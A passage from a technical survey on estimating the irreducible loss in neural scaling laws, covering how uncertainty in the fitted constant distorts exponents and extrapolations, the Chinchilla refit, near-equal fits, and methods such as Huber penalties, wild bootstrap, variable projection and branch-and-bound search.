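A straight line on such a plot is weak evidence for a power law, because E was chosen partly to make the line straight. The plot can also make the tail look more certain than it is. If E is uncertain by 0.03 nats, the reducible loss at 10^11 parameters in the example could be anywhere from 0.042 to 0.102, but error bars that show only the variation between runs omit this uncertainty. Fitting a new line to the plotted points omits it too, because the usual standard error for the slope treats E as exact.

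*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also fits the constant together with the other parameters and warns that an error in the constant can distort the exponents. It advises researchers to inspect the fit's errors and test its predictions on a larger run.

### Studies that rely on L − E

Qiu and colleagues used the reducible loss to compare entire training runs. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, each for roughly the compute-optimal number of tokens, on small generated images and on records of chess games. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the final losses. They then subtracted the fitted constant from each training run's loss curve and divided the result by its final value.

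The curves for different model sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another when plotted against the fraction of training completed, which the team calls scaling collapse. When the step size shrank toward zero at the end of a run, the curves often differed by less than repeated runs of a single model did. The collapse on the image data was best with the fitted constant and disappeared with constants far from it.

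After division by the final value, every curve ends at 1. Subtracting a wrong constant multiplies a curve's height above 1 by R/(R + δ), where R is the model's final reducible loss and δ is the error in the constant. Larger models have a smaller R, so the error changes their curves more, as it does with the slope, and the curves no longer collapse onto one another. Qiu and colleagues also prove that, for smooth loss curves whose best stopping point comes before the end of the curve, a perfect collapse requires the compute-optimal loss to follow a power law after the subtraction.

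Collapse offers some evidence about E beyond the final losses because it uses the whole of each run. But it rules out only constants far from the fitted one, and the constant and the curves come from the same training runs.

Subtracting the irreducible loss did not help in larger language models. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied about 600 training curves from models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. The curves aligned best when divided by their final loss, with nothing subtracted. The researchers leave the reason to future work.

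This is surprising because their own explanation of the collapse uses only the reducible loss. With Epoch's constants and 20 tokens per parameter, the reducible share of the final loss would fall from about 46 percent in the smallest of these models to 20 percent in the largest. If the irreducible loss is not subtracted, the curves' heights above 1 should differ by more than a factor of two. Epoch's constants come from other text and models, but the conflict is large enough that a good collapse cannot yet be used to measure E for language.

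Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, tested how their conclusions depend on E. They compared two kinds of model that process images and text. One kind has a visual encoder, a separate network pretrained to interpret images, while the other receives the image patches almost directly. For each kind, they estimated the lowest loss at six compute budgets spanning a tenfold range, then fitted a power law plus a constant.

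They assumed that both kinds have the same floor because both predict the same data. They explain that with so few points, separate floors could absorb differences between the kinds without being reliable estimates. The shared floors were 0.607 nats for text alone and 0.403 nats for what they call the multimodal loss, which is the loss on text that accompanies images.

They then fixed each floor at values from 0.05 to 1.45 times the fitted one and refitted the rest. Lowering the floor reduced every exponent, as the bias formula predicts:

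| Loss, for models with an encoder | Exponent at the fitted floor | Exponent at 0.05 times the fitted floor |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.098 | 0.073 |
| Multimodal | 0.300 | 0.144 |

The multimodal exponent fell by half and the text exponent by a quarter, but the multimodal exponent was still twice the text exponent. By the bias formula, these drops imply that roughly three quarters of the text loss and a little under half of the multimodal loss were reducible.

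The test is less convincing on whether the text floor is too low, because the highest value they tried was 0.88 nats. Epoch's figure is much higher, at 1.82, though it is for different text and tokens. A rough calculation with the same formula suggests that a text floor near 1.8 nats would raise the text exponent to about 0.3, the same as the multimodal exponent.

The comparison between the two kinds of model is less sensitive to the floor. The models without an encoder had the larger multimodal exponent at every floor tested, because an error in a shared floor changes both exponents in the same direction and by similar proportions. The amount of compute at which they would catch up is less certain. The fitted curves cross at 6.1 × 10²¹ operations, about six times the largest budget in the fit, but moving the floor by 10 percent in either direction puts the crossing anywhere from 4.8 × 10²¹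 to 9.0 × 10²¹.

Using the same loss floor for two designs can also determine which one appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm transformers, which apply normalisation before each main operation, with post-norm transformers, which apply it after. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million.

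With a separate irreducible loss for each version, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested, but with a shared irreducible loss, they predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. Both sets of curves predicted the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so this test didn't show which set was right. The team preferred pre-norm because it did better at the sizes they had trained and was easier to tune.

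They attribute the disagreement to sampling error in E. In a separate test, they fitted the same scaling law to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely. At large enough sizes, the difference between two extrapolated curves is mostly the difference between their estimates of E.

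## How precisely do training runs determine the irreducible loss?

A power law plus a constant has three unknowns, E, A and α, so estimating them takes at least three training runs. With exactly three runs, a short calculation shows how errors in the measured losses affect the estimate of E.

### Three runs

Suppose that each model is k times the size of the one before. Each step then multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, q = k^(−α), and the three losses are

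L₁ = E + R₁, L₂ = E + qR₁, L₃ = E + q²R₁

The product of the first and last reducible losses equals the square of the middle one:

(L₁ − E)(L₃ − E) = (L₂ − E)²

When the brackets are multiplied out, the E² terms cancel, which leaves the three-point formula from the previous section:

E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²)/(L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

The exponent can be calculated from the same losses without knowing E, because subtracting neighbouring losses removes it. The exponent is α = −ln q/ln k, where q = (L₂ − L₃)/(L₁ − L₂). The differences are small, so noise affects them more than it affects the losses themselves.

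Rounding the example curve's losses at 10^8, 10^9 and 10^10 parameters to three decimal places changes the estimated irreducible loss from 1.817 to 1.820. The estimate is this sensitive because the formula's denominator, which measures how much the curve bends between the runs, is only 0.24 nats.

To a first approximation, errors d₁, d₂ and d₃ in the three losses change E by

(q²d₁ − 2q·d₂ + d₃)/(1 − q)²

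If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of E is

σ·√(1 + 4q² + q⁴)/(1 − q)²

The table applies this to the example curve, with noise of 0.01 nats in each loss. That is half the variation that Kaplan's team estimated between random seeds.

| Model sizes | Multipliers on the errors in L₁, L₂, L₃ | Typical error in E (nats) | Typical error in α |
|---|---|---|---|
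| 10^8, 10^8.5, 10^9 | 4.1, −12.3, 9.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10^8, 10^9, 10^10 | 0.7, −3.0, 3.3 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 10^8, 10^10, 10^12 | 0.1, −0.6, 1.6 | 0.017 | 0.03 |

A tenfold range of sizes therefore gives almost no useful information about E, because the error of 0.16 nats equals the entire reducible loss of a model with 10 billion parameters and unlimited data. Repeating the runs shrinks the error only with the square root of the number of repeats, so the tenfold range would need about 13 runs at each size to match the precision of single runs over the hundredfold range.

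The error in E depends only on q and the noise, so enlarging all three models by the same factor leaves it unchanged as long as the noise stays the same. The error does grow relative to the reducible loss, which is smaller at the new sizes.

A reliable exponent at 10^10 parameters requires an error in the irreducible loss, E, of no more than 0.015 nats. Reaching that accuracy with three model sizes from 10^8 to 10^10 parameters would take about nine runs per size if the noise per run is 0.01 nats, and about 36 if it is 0.02 nats.

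The irreducible loss E is harder to estimate from a series of runs that varies compute, because the reducible loss falls more slowly with compute. With an exponent of 0.178, three runs over a hundredfold range of compute leave an error of 0.15 nats in E. Reducing the error to about 0.04 nats requires a ten-thousandfold range.

The approximation understates the possible error in E when the range is short. If the middle loss in the ladder from 10^8 to 10^9 is 0.02 nats too low, the three-point formula gives E = 1.98 and α = 0.52. If it is 0.02 nats too high, the formula gives E = 1.35 and α = 0.19. At 0.033 nats too high, the points would lie on a straight line on log-log axes, and the formula would give E = 0.

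### Why E, A and α trade off

Real ladders often have dozens or hundreds of runs, and averaging over them reduces the noise. But changes in one of the three parameters can still offset changes in the others.

If a researcher raises E slightly, the reducible loss has to shrink by the same amount at every model size to keep the fit. This cut is proportionally bigger for larger models, so the reducible loss has to fall more steeply with size, which requires a larger α. A then has to rise too, because it is the reducible loss that the curve implies for a model with a single parameter, and a steeper curve reaches a higher value there.

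The compensation is exact at two sizes and close between them. The three curves below all agree with the example curve at 10^8 and 10^10 parameters:

| E | α | A | Loss at 10^9 (nats) | Loss at 10^12 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.750 | 0.289 | 178 | 2.193 | 1.810 |
| 1.817 | 0.348 | 482 | 2.174 | 1.850 |
| 1.870 | 0.420 | 1,689 | 2.153 | 1.886 |

At 10^9 parameters, neighbouring curves differ by about 0.02 nats, no more than the variation between seeds. Yet A varies almost tenfold across the curves, and the top curve eventually falls below the irreducible loss of the bottom one.

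In the space of possible values for E, A and α, the good fits form a long, narrow region along which all three parameters rise together. The region is so narrow that, in the three-run calculation, errors in E and α have a correlation of 0.97 over the hundredfold range and 0.99 over the tenfold range. Zhao and Ren describe the same coupling, warning that estimating the floor adds uncertainty tied to the amplitude and the slope.

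The problem is common in curve fitting. *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (2009) argues that models with many parameters in effect interpolate between data points. Points close enough together to be highly correlated constrain only a few combinations of the parameters. *Improvements to the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm for nonlinear least-squares minimization* (2012) compares the resulting error landscape to narrow, winding canyons surrounded by plateaus. An optimiser, the program that searches for the best fit, can find a canyon quickly but then move along it very slowly.

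The two-variable formula has a second trade-off, among E, B and β, because the data term also has to level off at E. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which treats dataset size and training length as separate variables, calls E the hardest parameter to identify. Isolating E requires training a large model on a large dataset for a long time, and such runs are the most expensive.

These trade-offs left E poorly determined in a particle physics study. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, into 210 categories. They fitted the two-variable formula to 136 combinations of compute and model size. The best fit put E at the lowest value the search allowed, practically zero. When they changed the fitting criterion or left out a fifth of the points, E ranged from 0 to about 0.2, but the quality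 of the fit barely changed. They report only an upper limit on E.

The irreducible loss E cannot be zero, because some jets are ambiguous. As E increased from 0 to 0.2, the data exponent β rose from 0.059 to as much as 0.09. The runs constrained the size exponent α only to between about 0.14 and 0.29. They did determine the size term, A/N^α, well for a model with 6.6 million parameters, near the middle of the data. Its value there was 0.057, so the range for α implies that the coefficient A is between about 0.5 and 5.

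### The Chinchilla replication

The best-known estimate of E for language comes from Hoffmann's runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data behind it from a published graph. The graph showed each training run as a dot, with its position giving the model size and compute and its colour giving the loss. They read both from the graphics file. The colour scale had 256 steps, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01 nats.

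They recovered 245 runs and excluded five with unusually high losses, all trained on very little data for their model size. They fitted the two-variable formula with Hoffmann's own method, which penalises errors in the logarithm of the loss. To estimate the uncertainty, they used a bootstrap, refitting the formula to 4,000 random samples of 240 runs, each drawn from the remaining 240 with repeats allowed. The spread of the results gives the standard errors.

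| Parameter | Hoffmann's fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The two estimates of E differ by 0.124 nats, or about 7 percent. This difference is large compared with the reducible loss of large models. With the refitted constants and unlimited data, the difference is about three quarters of the reducible loss at 10^10 parameters, 1.7 times at 10^11, and nearly four times at 10^12.

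Near the middle of the data, the two fits give almost the same loss. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both give 2.530 nats. Hoffmann's fit has a lower E but also a lower β, which makes its data term larger and offsets the difference. For Chinchilla itself, the original fit gives 1.921 nats and the refit gives 1.974, a gap of 0.053 nats. The gap approaches 0.124 nats, the difference between the two estimates of E, only as parameters and tokens both go to infinity.

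The disagreement came mainly from a mistake in the optimisation. An optimiser adjusts the parameters step by step and stops when further steps improve the fit too little. Hoffmann's team averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it. This made the penalty and its improvements much smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the team's lead authors confirmed the cause after the first version of the replication appeared.

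Rounding made the published formula even less accurate. The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. For a dataset of 10^11 tokens, the rounded exponent raises the data term by about 13 percent, or 0.04 nats. Correcting the rounding removed most of the misfit visible in a plot of the errors, but the unrounded parameters still fitted significantly worse than the refit.

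The early stop also explains the original study's implausibly narrow confidence intervals. In the bootstrap by Hoffmann's team, the optimiser stopped early in every refit, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values and the estimates varied far too little. The team reported that the best model size grows as compute to the power a, with a between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018 for a, which implies an 80 percent interval about 50 times as wide. Hoffmann's team had over 400 runs, but an interval as narrow as theirs would need about 600,000, because intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs.

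A good reason to prefer the refit is that it implies about 20 training tokens per parameter for a compute-optimal model, which agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods and with how the team trained Chinchilla. The original parameters imply about 70. Barkeshli and colleagues also obtained E = 1.8172, but they used the same reconstructed losses and the same code, so their result checks the calculation but adds no new evidence about E.

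Even the corrected estimate of E depends on a few runs. Including the five outliers raises E to 1.89, with a standard error of 0.044, and raises β from 0.37 to 0.45. Besiroglu and colleagues note that their main conclusions still hold, but these outliers, 2 percent of the runs, shift E by more than two of the original standard errors. These runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, far from the conditions under which a model approaches the irreducible loss. They affect E because they change the shape of the data term, which the formula extrapolates to unlimited data.

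The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the refitted E is about 0.18 nats below 2.00 nats, the lowest loss on the graph's colour scale.

### Near-equal fits

Besiroglu and colleagues could reject Hoffmann's parameters because the best fit was clearly better. Often the choice is less clear because there are near-equal fits, which are parameter choices that match the observed losses almost equally well but may extrapolate differently.

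The overlapping image-classification curves of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues are an early example. The curve with an exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but the one with an exponent of 0.40 extrapolated best. Halving the reducible error would take about 18 times as much data with an exponent of 0.24 and under six times as much with 0.40. The extrapolation test covered only one network and one task, and it reached only two to four times beyond the fitted data.

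Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for near-equal fits systematically. They took four scaling ladders from earlier work:

| Ladder | Runs | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's models trained on the DCLM text collection | 149 | 1.1 × 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Delphi, an open suite of models | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla, from Epoch's reconstruction | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
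| Meta's Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 |

For each ladder, they fitted the two-variable formula in the standard way, running an optimiser from 3,125 combinations of starting values and keeping the best result. They then searched for other formula parameters that fitted the same runs at least as well. Among these, they picked the ones that gave the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the largest compute in the ladder, with 20 tokens per model parameter.

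The two extreme curves implied amounts of compute for the same target loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. The curve is so flat at high compute that a modest difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With Epoch's constants, starting from 300 times the largest compute in the Chinchilla ladder, a 14-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats and a 146-fold increase lowers it by about 0.09.

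Part of this spread came from poor optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a branch-and-bound algorithm, which can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one, and found that the standard fits left the fitting criterion 2 to 180 percent above its minimum. Fewer curves would match a better fit, and the spread did generally narrow when they used more starting points. But their search for the extreme curves was not exhaustive, so the true spread among fits at least as good as the standard one could be wider. The factors of 14 and 146 therefore don't measure the ambiguity that would remain after perfect optimisation.

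Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten synthetic losses at between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, with 2 percent noise, and fitted a power law plus a constant. Two fits had values of the fitting criterion within 0.12 percent of each other. The algorithm proved that the better one was within 0.02 percent of the optimum, so better optimisation could not have settled the choice between them. Yet at 300 times the largest compute, the two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed for a given loss.

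This example was designed to be ambiguous, so the factor of 74.6 doesn't show what is typical. The data came from two power laws joined at a bend, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33 and an irreducible loss of zero. Every fit within 1 percent of the optimum gave a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at the target scale, but the equation that generated the data gives about 0.045. A complete list of near-equal fits shows how much the forecasts from one formula can vary, but the true loss can still fall outside that range if the formula is wrong.

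In another synthetic test, the data did follow a power law plus a constant, with E = 0.5 and α = 0.21. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped the set of acceptable parameters and found "an elongated, curved region", as expected from the trade-off. To make the shape visible, they accepted fits whose criterion value was up to about 90 times the minimum, so the region's length exaggerates the uncertainty.

A fitted scaling law can predict losses accurately even when the training runs leave the irreducible loss uncertain. Uslu and colleagues could not distinguish an irreducible loss of 0 from one of 0.2, but they used their fit to predict the losses of five larger models before training them. The largest used 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. All five predictions were within 0.7 percent of the measured losses, and the average error was 0.26 percent.

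In a rough calculation, two curves with irreducible losses of 0 and 0.2 are given the same loss and slope at the middle of the fitted data. The largest models were trained on about 50 times that much data, where the two curves differ by only 0.006, or less than 1 percent of the loss. The irreducible loss has little effect at that distance because the loss falls so slowly with data.

For the same reason, 1 percent is not a very demanding standard here. The measured loss fell by only 3.5 percent from the smallest of the five models to the largest, from 0.786 to 0.758. Across the four largest, the fit predicted that the loss would fall by 0.0165, but it fell by 0.0123. A positive floor would make the loss flatten early like this. Repeating the training data might also do so, since these models went through their data about 2.8 times, while the smaller runs had used less than one pass.

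### What the error bars leave out

A standard error for E measures only how much the estimate would vary with different noise or a different sample of runs, assuming the formula is right. Several other sources of error can be as large.

*M3* (2026), which describes a generative model of financial market data, fits a scaling law to 20 runs, covering five model sizes from 9.66 million to 1.27 billion parameters and four amounts of data. The fitted E is 5.370, with a 95 percent interval from 4.972 to 5.562. The interval extends about twice as far below the estimate as above it, as the three-run calculation would suggest, because noise that makes the curve look straighter can lower the fitted E a great deal.

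This interval comes from reshuffling the fit's errors among the 20 runs. *M3* acknowledges that this method cannot capture how the losses would change if the models were trained again, since each combination of size and data was run only once. Mlodozeniec and Frei note the same limitation in their four ladders, where each loss comes from a single run and a different random seed could change both the best fit and the set of fits that are nearly as good.

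The estimates also depend on which runs are included in the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the fitted parameters shifted with the fitting window (the range of sizes or data used) in nearly all their compute-optimal fits and also in Hoffmann's data. Their confidence intervals don't include this effect. For the one-variable fits, they kept the sizes fixed, randomly flipped the signs of the fit's errors to create artificial losses, and refitted the curve 4,000 times, always with the same window and formula. They left a full analysis of this sensitivity to later work.

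If the formula were exactly right, changing the window would change the precision of the estimates but would not shift them systematically. If the formula is wrong, the estimates can shift, as they do for the synthetic curve with two joined power laws. Fitting three noise-free losses at 10^17, 10^19 and 10^21 operations gives E = 0.13, while fitting three losses above the bend gives E = 0, the true value. Both fitted curves pass exactly through their three points, so the residuals don't reveal a problem in either fit.

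The early part of a real curve can bias the estimate in the same way. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this on a simulated classification task where the true floor was known, fitting a power law plus a constant after discarding training sets below various sizes. The fit was accurate only when all the remaining data lay in the range where the power law held. Dropping the small runs removes this bias but also narrows the range of sizes, which makes E much less certain.

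Hoffmann's data show some signs that the two-variable formula is only approximate. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size, the data exponent was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, although the formula requires the same value for every size. The separate curves reduced the mean squared error about sixfold, but some improvement was inevitable because they had many more parameters. The exponents of short individual curves are also noisy.

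E can also change with the way the models are trained. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the same web text at two strengths of weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters toward zero during training. They fitted the two-variable formula separately to the runs that used each token once:

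| Parameter | Standard weight decay (60 runs) | Strong weight decay (53 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.838 | 2.046 |
| α | 0.300 | 0.297 |
| B | 4,964 | 25,510 |
| β | 0.427 | 0.525 |

Both fits explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the losses, but their values of E differed by 0.21 nats. The entropy of the text cannot depend on weight decay, so at least one of these values is not the entropy.

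B and β rose along with E, as they would if the fit had moved along the trade-off, but this probably does not fully explain the change. For a model with 250 million parameters, the two fitted curves differ by only 0.02 nats at 400 million tokens but by 0.15 nats at 6 billion, the largest dataset in the study, so strong weight decay had already raised the loss considerably within the range of the data. The sets of runs also differed slightly, and Lovelace and colleagues give no standard errors for these constants, so it is unclear how much of the 0.21 nats each cause accounts for.

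Lovelace and colleagues also tested whether constants carry over from one study to another. Earlier researchers had taken constants fitted to some of Hoffmann's runs on C4, a collection of web text, and applied them to their own models trained on C4. Those constants explained 71 percent of the variation in the losses of 29 single-pass runs. Refitting the formula to the 29 runs raised this to 99 percent. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in tokens, preprocessing and training code.

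## How should the curve be fitted?

To fit a power law plus a constant, a researcher looks for the values of E, A and α that together bring the curve closest to the measured losses. The result depends on how the researcher defines "closest", where the search starts and which runs supply the losses. Four invented runs will illustrate the steps. Their losses are the example curve's values with errors of less than 0.01 nats added:

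| Parameters | 10^8 | 10^9 | 10^10 | 10^11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats) | 2.61 | 2.18 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

### Rescaling and starting values

Barkeshli and colleagues give a complete recipe for the one-variable curve. They first divide every x by x₀, the median x in the data, which turns the formula into

L = E + A′·(x/x₀)^(−α)

The curve is unchanged, but its coefficient is now A′, the reducible loss at a size x₀ in the middle of the data, instead of A, the reducible loss of a model with one parameter. This makes the search easier because A′ varies much less than A. The three curves in the previous section agree at 10^8 and 10^10 parameters, but their values of A run from 178 to 1,689. If x₀ is 10^9, their values of A′ run only from 0.44 down to 0.28. The optimiser adjusts ln A′ and ln α, so neither A′ nor α can become negative.

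An optimiser can stop at a local minimum, a fit that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The recipe therefore runs the optimiser from 40 starting points and keeps the best result. Some starting points are random. For the others, the team picks a trial E from the range of the measured losses, subtracts it from each loss and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the remainders, which gives starting values for A′ and α. A rough E does little harm because the optimiser then adjusts all three parameters.

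Starting a fit only from published parameter values is risky. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla losses starting from Hoffmann's published parameters and got almost the same parameters back, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Someone who had tried only the published values could have mistaken this for a successful replication.

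### Which errors to penalise

The difference between a fitted and a measured loss is called a residual. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared residuals, so one bad run can pull the whole curve towards it. The Huber penalty limits this pull. For a residual r and a cutoff δ, it is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

Beyond the cutoff, the penalty grows in proportion to the error instead of its square.

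The choice of δ matters as much as the choice of penalty. Barkeshli and colleagues set δ from the spread of the losses themselves. For the four runs above, their rule gives a δ of about 0.2 nats. Every residual is far smaller than that, so the fit is ordinary least squares. They acknowledge that this happens when the noise is small.

Hoffmann's team instead applied the Huber penalty to the logarithm of the loss, with δ = 0.001. At a loss of 2 nats, this cutoff corresponds to an error of 0.002 nats, a tenth of the variation that Kaplan's team saw between seeds. With that much variation, nearly all the residuals exceed the cutoff, so the fit in effect minimises absolute errors.

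To keep E, A and B positive, they wrote them as exp(e), exp(a) and exp(b). The logarithm of the predicted loss is then

ln L = ln[exp(e) + exp(a − α·ln N) + exp(b − β·ln D)]

This form, called log-sum-exp, lets the optimiser work with numbers of similar size even though A and B can be in the hundreds or thousands. The optimiser starts from each of the 4,500 combinations of five values of e, six each of a and b, and five each of α and β.

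Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted the same 217 Chinchilla runs with different criteria:

| Criterion | E | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the loss | 1.905 | 0.351 | 0.459 |
| Squared error in the log of the loss | 1.893 | 0.352 | 0.443 |
| Huber penalty | 1.827 | 0.324 | 0.408 |

Taking logarithms changed E by only 0.012 nats, as expected, since the logarithm of the total loss reweights the runs only mildly. In the four-run example, the same error in nats counts about twice as much at 10^11 parameters as at 10^8. Taking the logarithm of L − E instead can change the weights several hundredfold. Switching to the Huber penalty lowered E by 0.078 nats, probably because it reduced the influence of outliers. That drop is more than twice the standard error that Besiroglu's team reported.

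Squared error in the loss is the natural choice if the noise is the same size at every scale, and squared error in the logarithm of the loss if the noise is proportional to the loss. Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence that the noise changed with compute in the residuals from six sets of real runs, which favours fitting the raw loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei report, as an informal observation, that criteria based on the logarithm gave better extrapolations, but they regard the best choice as an open question. A researcher can fit both ways in minutes, and a large difference in E between the two fits suggests that the estimate depends heavily on a few runs.

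### Intervals from a wild bootstrap

The sign-flipping method that Barkeshli and colleagues use for their intervals is a wild bootstrap. Each artificial loss is the fitted value plus or minus that run's own residual. The best least-squares curve for the four runs gives 1.977 nats at 10^10 parameters, where the measured loss is 1.970, so the artificial loss for that run is either 1.970 or 1.984. Each run's residual keeps its size, so the method allows for noise that is larger at some scales than at others.

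For a 95 percent interval, the team starts with the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the estimates from the 4,000 refits, then shifts them with two corrections. The first depends on how many of those estimates fall below the original estimate, which should be about half. The second depends on skewness, which the team measures by leaving out one run at a time and refitting. These corrections suit E, whose errors tend to be larger on the low side.

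The method works badly with very few runs. Four runs allow only 16 patterns of signs, so most of the 4,000 refits are repeats. The residuals also tend to be smaller than the noise, because fitting pulls the curve towards the points. With three fitted parameters and n runs, the typical residual is √((n − 3)/n) times the noise, which is 0.5 times for four runs and 0.84 times for ten. The recipe does not correct for this. Each refit also starts from the original solution, which makes it less likely to find a fit that is nearly as good but has very different parameters.

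### Searching over the exponent alone

A method called variable projection reduces the search to the exponent. Suppose that α is fixed. Then z = (x/x_min)^(−α), where x_min is the smallest size in the data, is a known number for each run, and the formula becomes

L = E + A′·z

This is a straight line on ordinary axes, with intercept E and slope A′. Least squares gives the best line exactly, with no starting values. The researcher repeats the calculation for many values of α and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. For the four runs, the results are:

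| α | Best E | Best A′ | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.705 | 0.891 | 0.00186 |
| 0.30 | 1.771 | 0.834 | 0.00041 |
| 0.34 | 1.810 | 0.801 | 0.00008 |
| 0.35 | 1.818 | 0.794 | 0.00010 |
| 0.40 | 1.853 | 0.765 | 0.00071 |

The best fit has an α of about 0.34 and an E of 1.81 nats, close to the true values of 0.348 and 1.817. The researcher still fits a straight line, but doesn't need to know E in advance.

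The table also shows how uncertain the fit is. If the noise in each loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the usual 95 percent interval contains every α whose sum of squared errors is within 3.84 × 0.01², or 0.00038, of the minimum. That interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.39, and the best-fitting E rises from 1.77 to 1.84 across it. Even with this little noise, four runs over a thousandfold range of sizes determine E only to within about 0.04 nats.

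For the two-variable formula, the researcher searches only over α and β, and solves for E, A and B at each pair of values. Czech and colleagues recommend this because searching over all five parameters is numerically difficult. On one artificial loss surface, the fitting criterion was about 3.5 × 10^11 times as steep in its steepest direction as in its flattest. An optimiser can make good progress in the steep directions and stop before it has found the best values along the flat ones. Searching only over α and β reduced the ratio to about 11. A grid of 1,024 starting points also allows 32 values per parameter in a two-parameter search, but only four in a five-parameter search.

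In a test on noisy artificial losses, with 9,216 fits per method, the largest error in the exponent that sets the best model size was 34 percent with variable projection, 44 percent with Hoffmann's criterion and a grid of starts, and 296 percent with a single random start. The typical errors of the first two methods were about equal, so the advantage of variable projection over the second is mostly that it avoids rare failures. Variable projection makes the best fit easier to find, but it cannot make E more certain. A well-run five-parameter search with the same squared-error criterion gave the same E, 1.905, for the Chinchilla runs.

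Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that the shortcut does not apply directly to Hoffmann's criterion. The logarithm of E + A′·z is not linear in E and A′, so least squares cannot solve for them exactly, and a researcher using that criterion has to search for them too.

Many developers avoid the full fit by using Hoffmann's second method. For each compute budget, they fit a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and find its lowest point. They then fit a line through the lowest points. The line shows how to divide compute between parameters and data, but the method gives no value for E. Czech and colleagues show that the method can be biased even without noise, because the true curves are not parabolas and the tested sizes are often not centred on the lowest point. For Meta's Llama 3 runs, they estimate that it overestimated the best number of training tokens by about 60 percent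 at the scale of the largest model, an error that would waste 6.5 percent of the compute. After they removed badly placed runs, the two methods nearly agreed.

### A search with a guarantee

Multiple starts make a good fit likely but cannot prove that no better one exists. The branch-and-bound search of Mlodozeniec and Frei can, and it works with Hoffmann's criterion. They rewrite the curve as

L = E + C·r^s, with C = A·x_min^(−α), r = e^(−α) and s = ln(x/x_min)

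C is the reducible loss at the smallest size in the data, and s is zero or positive for every run. Raising E, C or r therefore never lowers the predicted loss.

This makes it easy to check a whole region of parameter values at once. For example, one box might have E between 1.95 and 2.00, C between 0.60 and 0.70, and α between 0.3 and 0.4. The lowest prediction for each run comes from the corner with the lowest E, C and r (and so the highest α). At 10^11 parameters, that corner gives 1.95 + 0.60 × 10^(−1.2), or 1.988 nats. The measured loss is 1.89, so every curve in the box is too high by at least 0.098 nats. For any of these curves, the squared error on this run alone is over 100 times the best fit's total, so the researcher can discard the box.

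The algorithm begins with one large box and computes such a lower bound on the fitting criterion from all the runs. It splits the box in two, tries a few points in each half, and discards any half whose lower bound is higher than the best value of the criterion found so far. It then repeats this with the remaining box that has the lowest bound. It stops when the best value found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound, because no other fit could then be better by more than that tolerance.

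A second search finds the highest predicted loss at a target scale among all fits within, for example, 1 percent of the optimum. The algorithm examines boxes in order of their highest possible prediction and discards those that contain no acceptable fit. It stops when every fit in the box at the top of the list meets a slightly looser tolerance. A matching search finds the lowest prediction, and the two results give the range of forecasts. With a three-parameter curve and ten synthetic losses, each search took less than a minute.

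The two-variable formula has five parameters, so in the worst case halving the tolerance multiplies the number of splits by 32, compared with 8 for three parameters. Mlodozeniec and Frei could still certify the best fit for four real ladders, but certifying forecast ranges at tight tolerances needed more computation than they had available, so the spreads in the previous section came from an ordinary local search.

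The guarantee covers only parameter values inside the starting box. The tolerance is not a confidence level, so a range built from fits within 1 percent of the optimum can be much too narrow to express the uncertainty due to noise. For ten runs with independent, normally distributed errors, a 95 percent interval would include fits whose total squared error is up to about 80 percent above the minimum.

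### Choosing the runs

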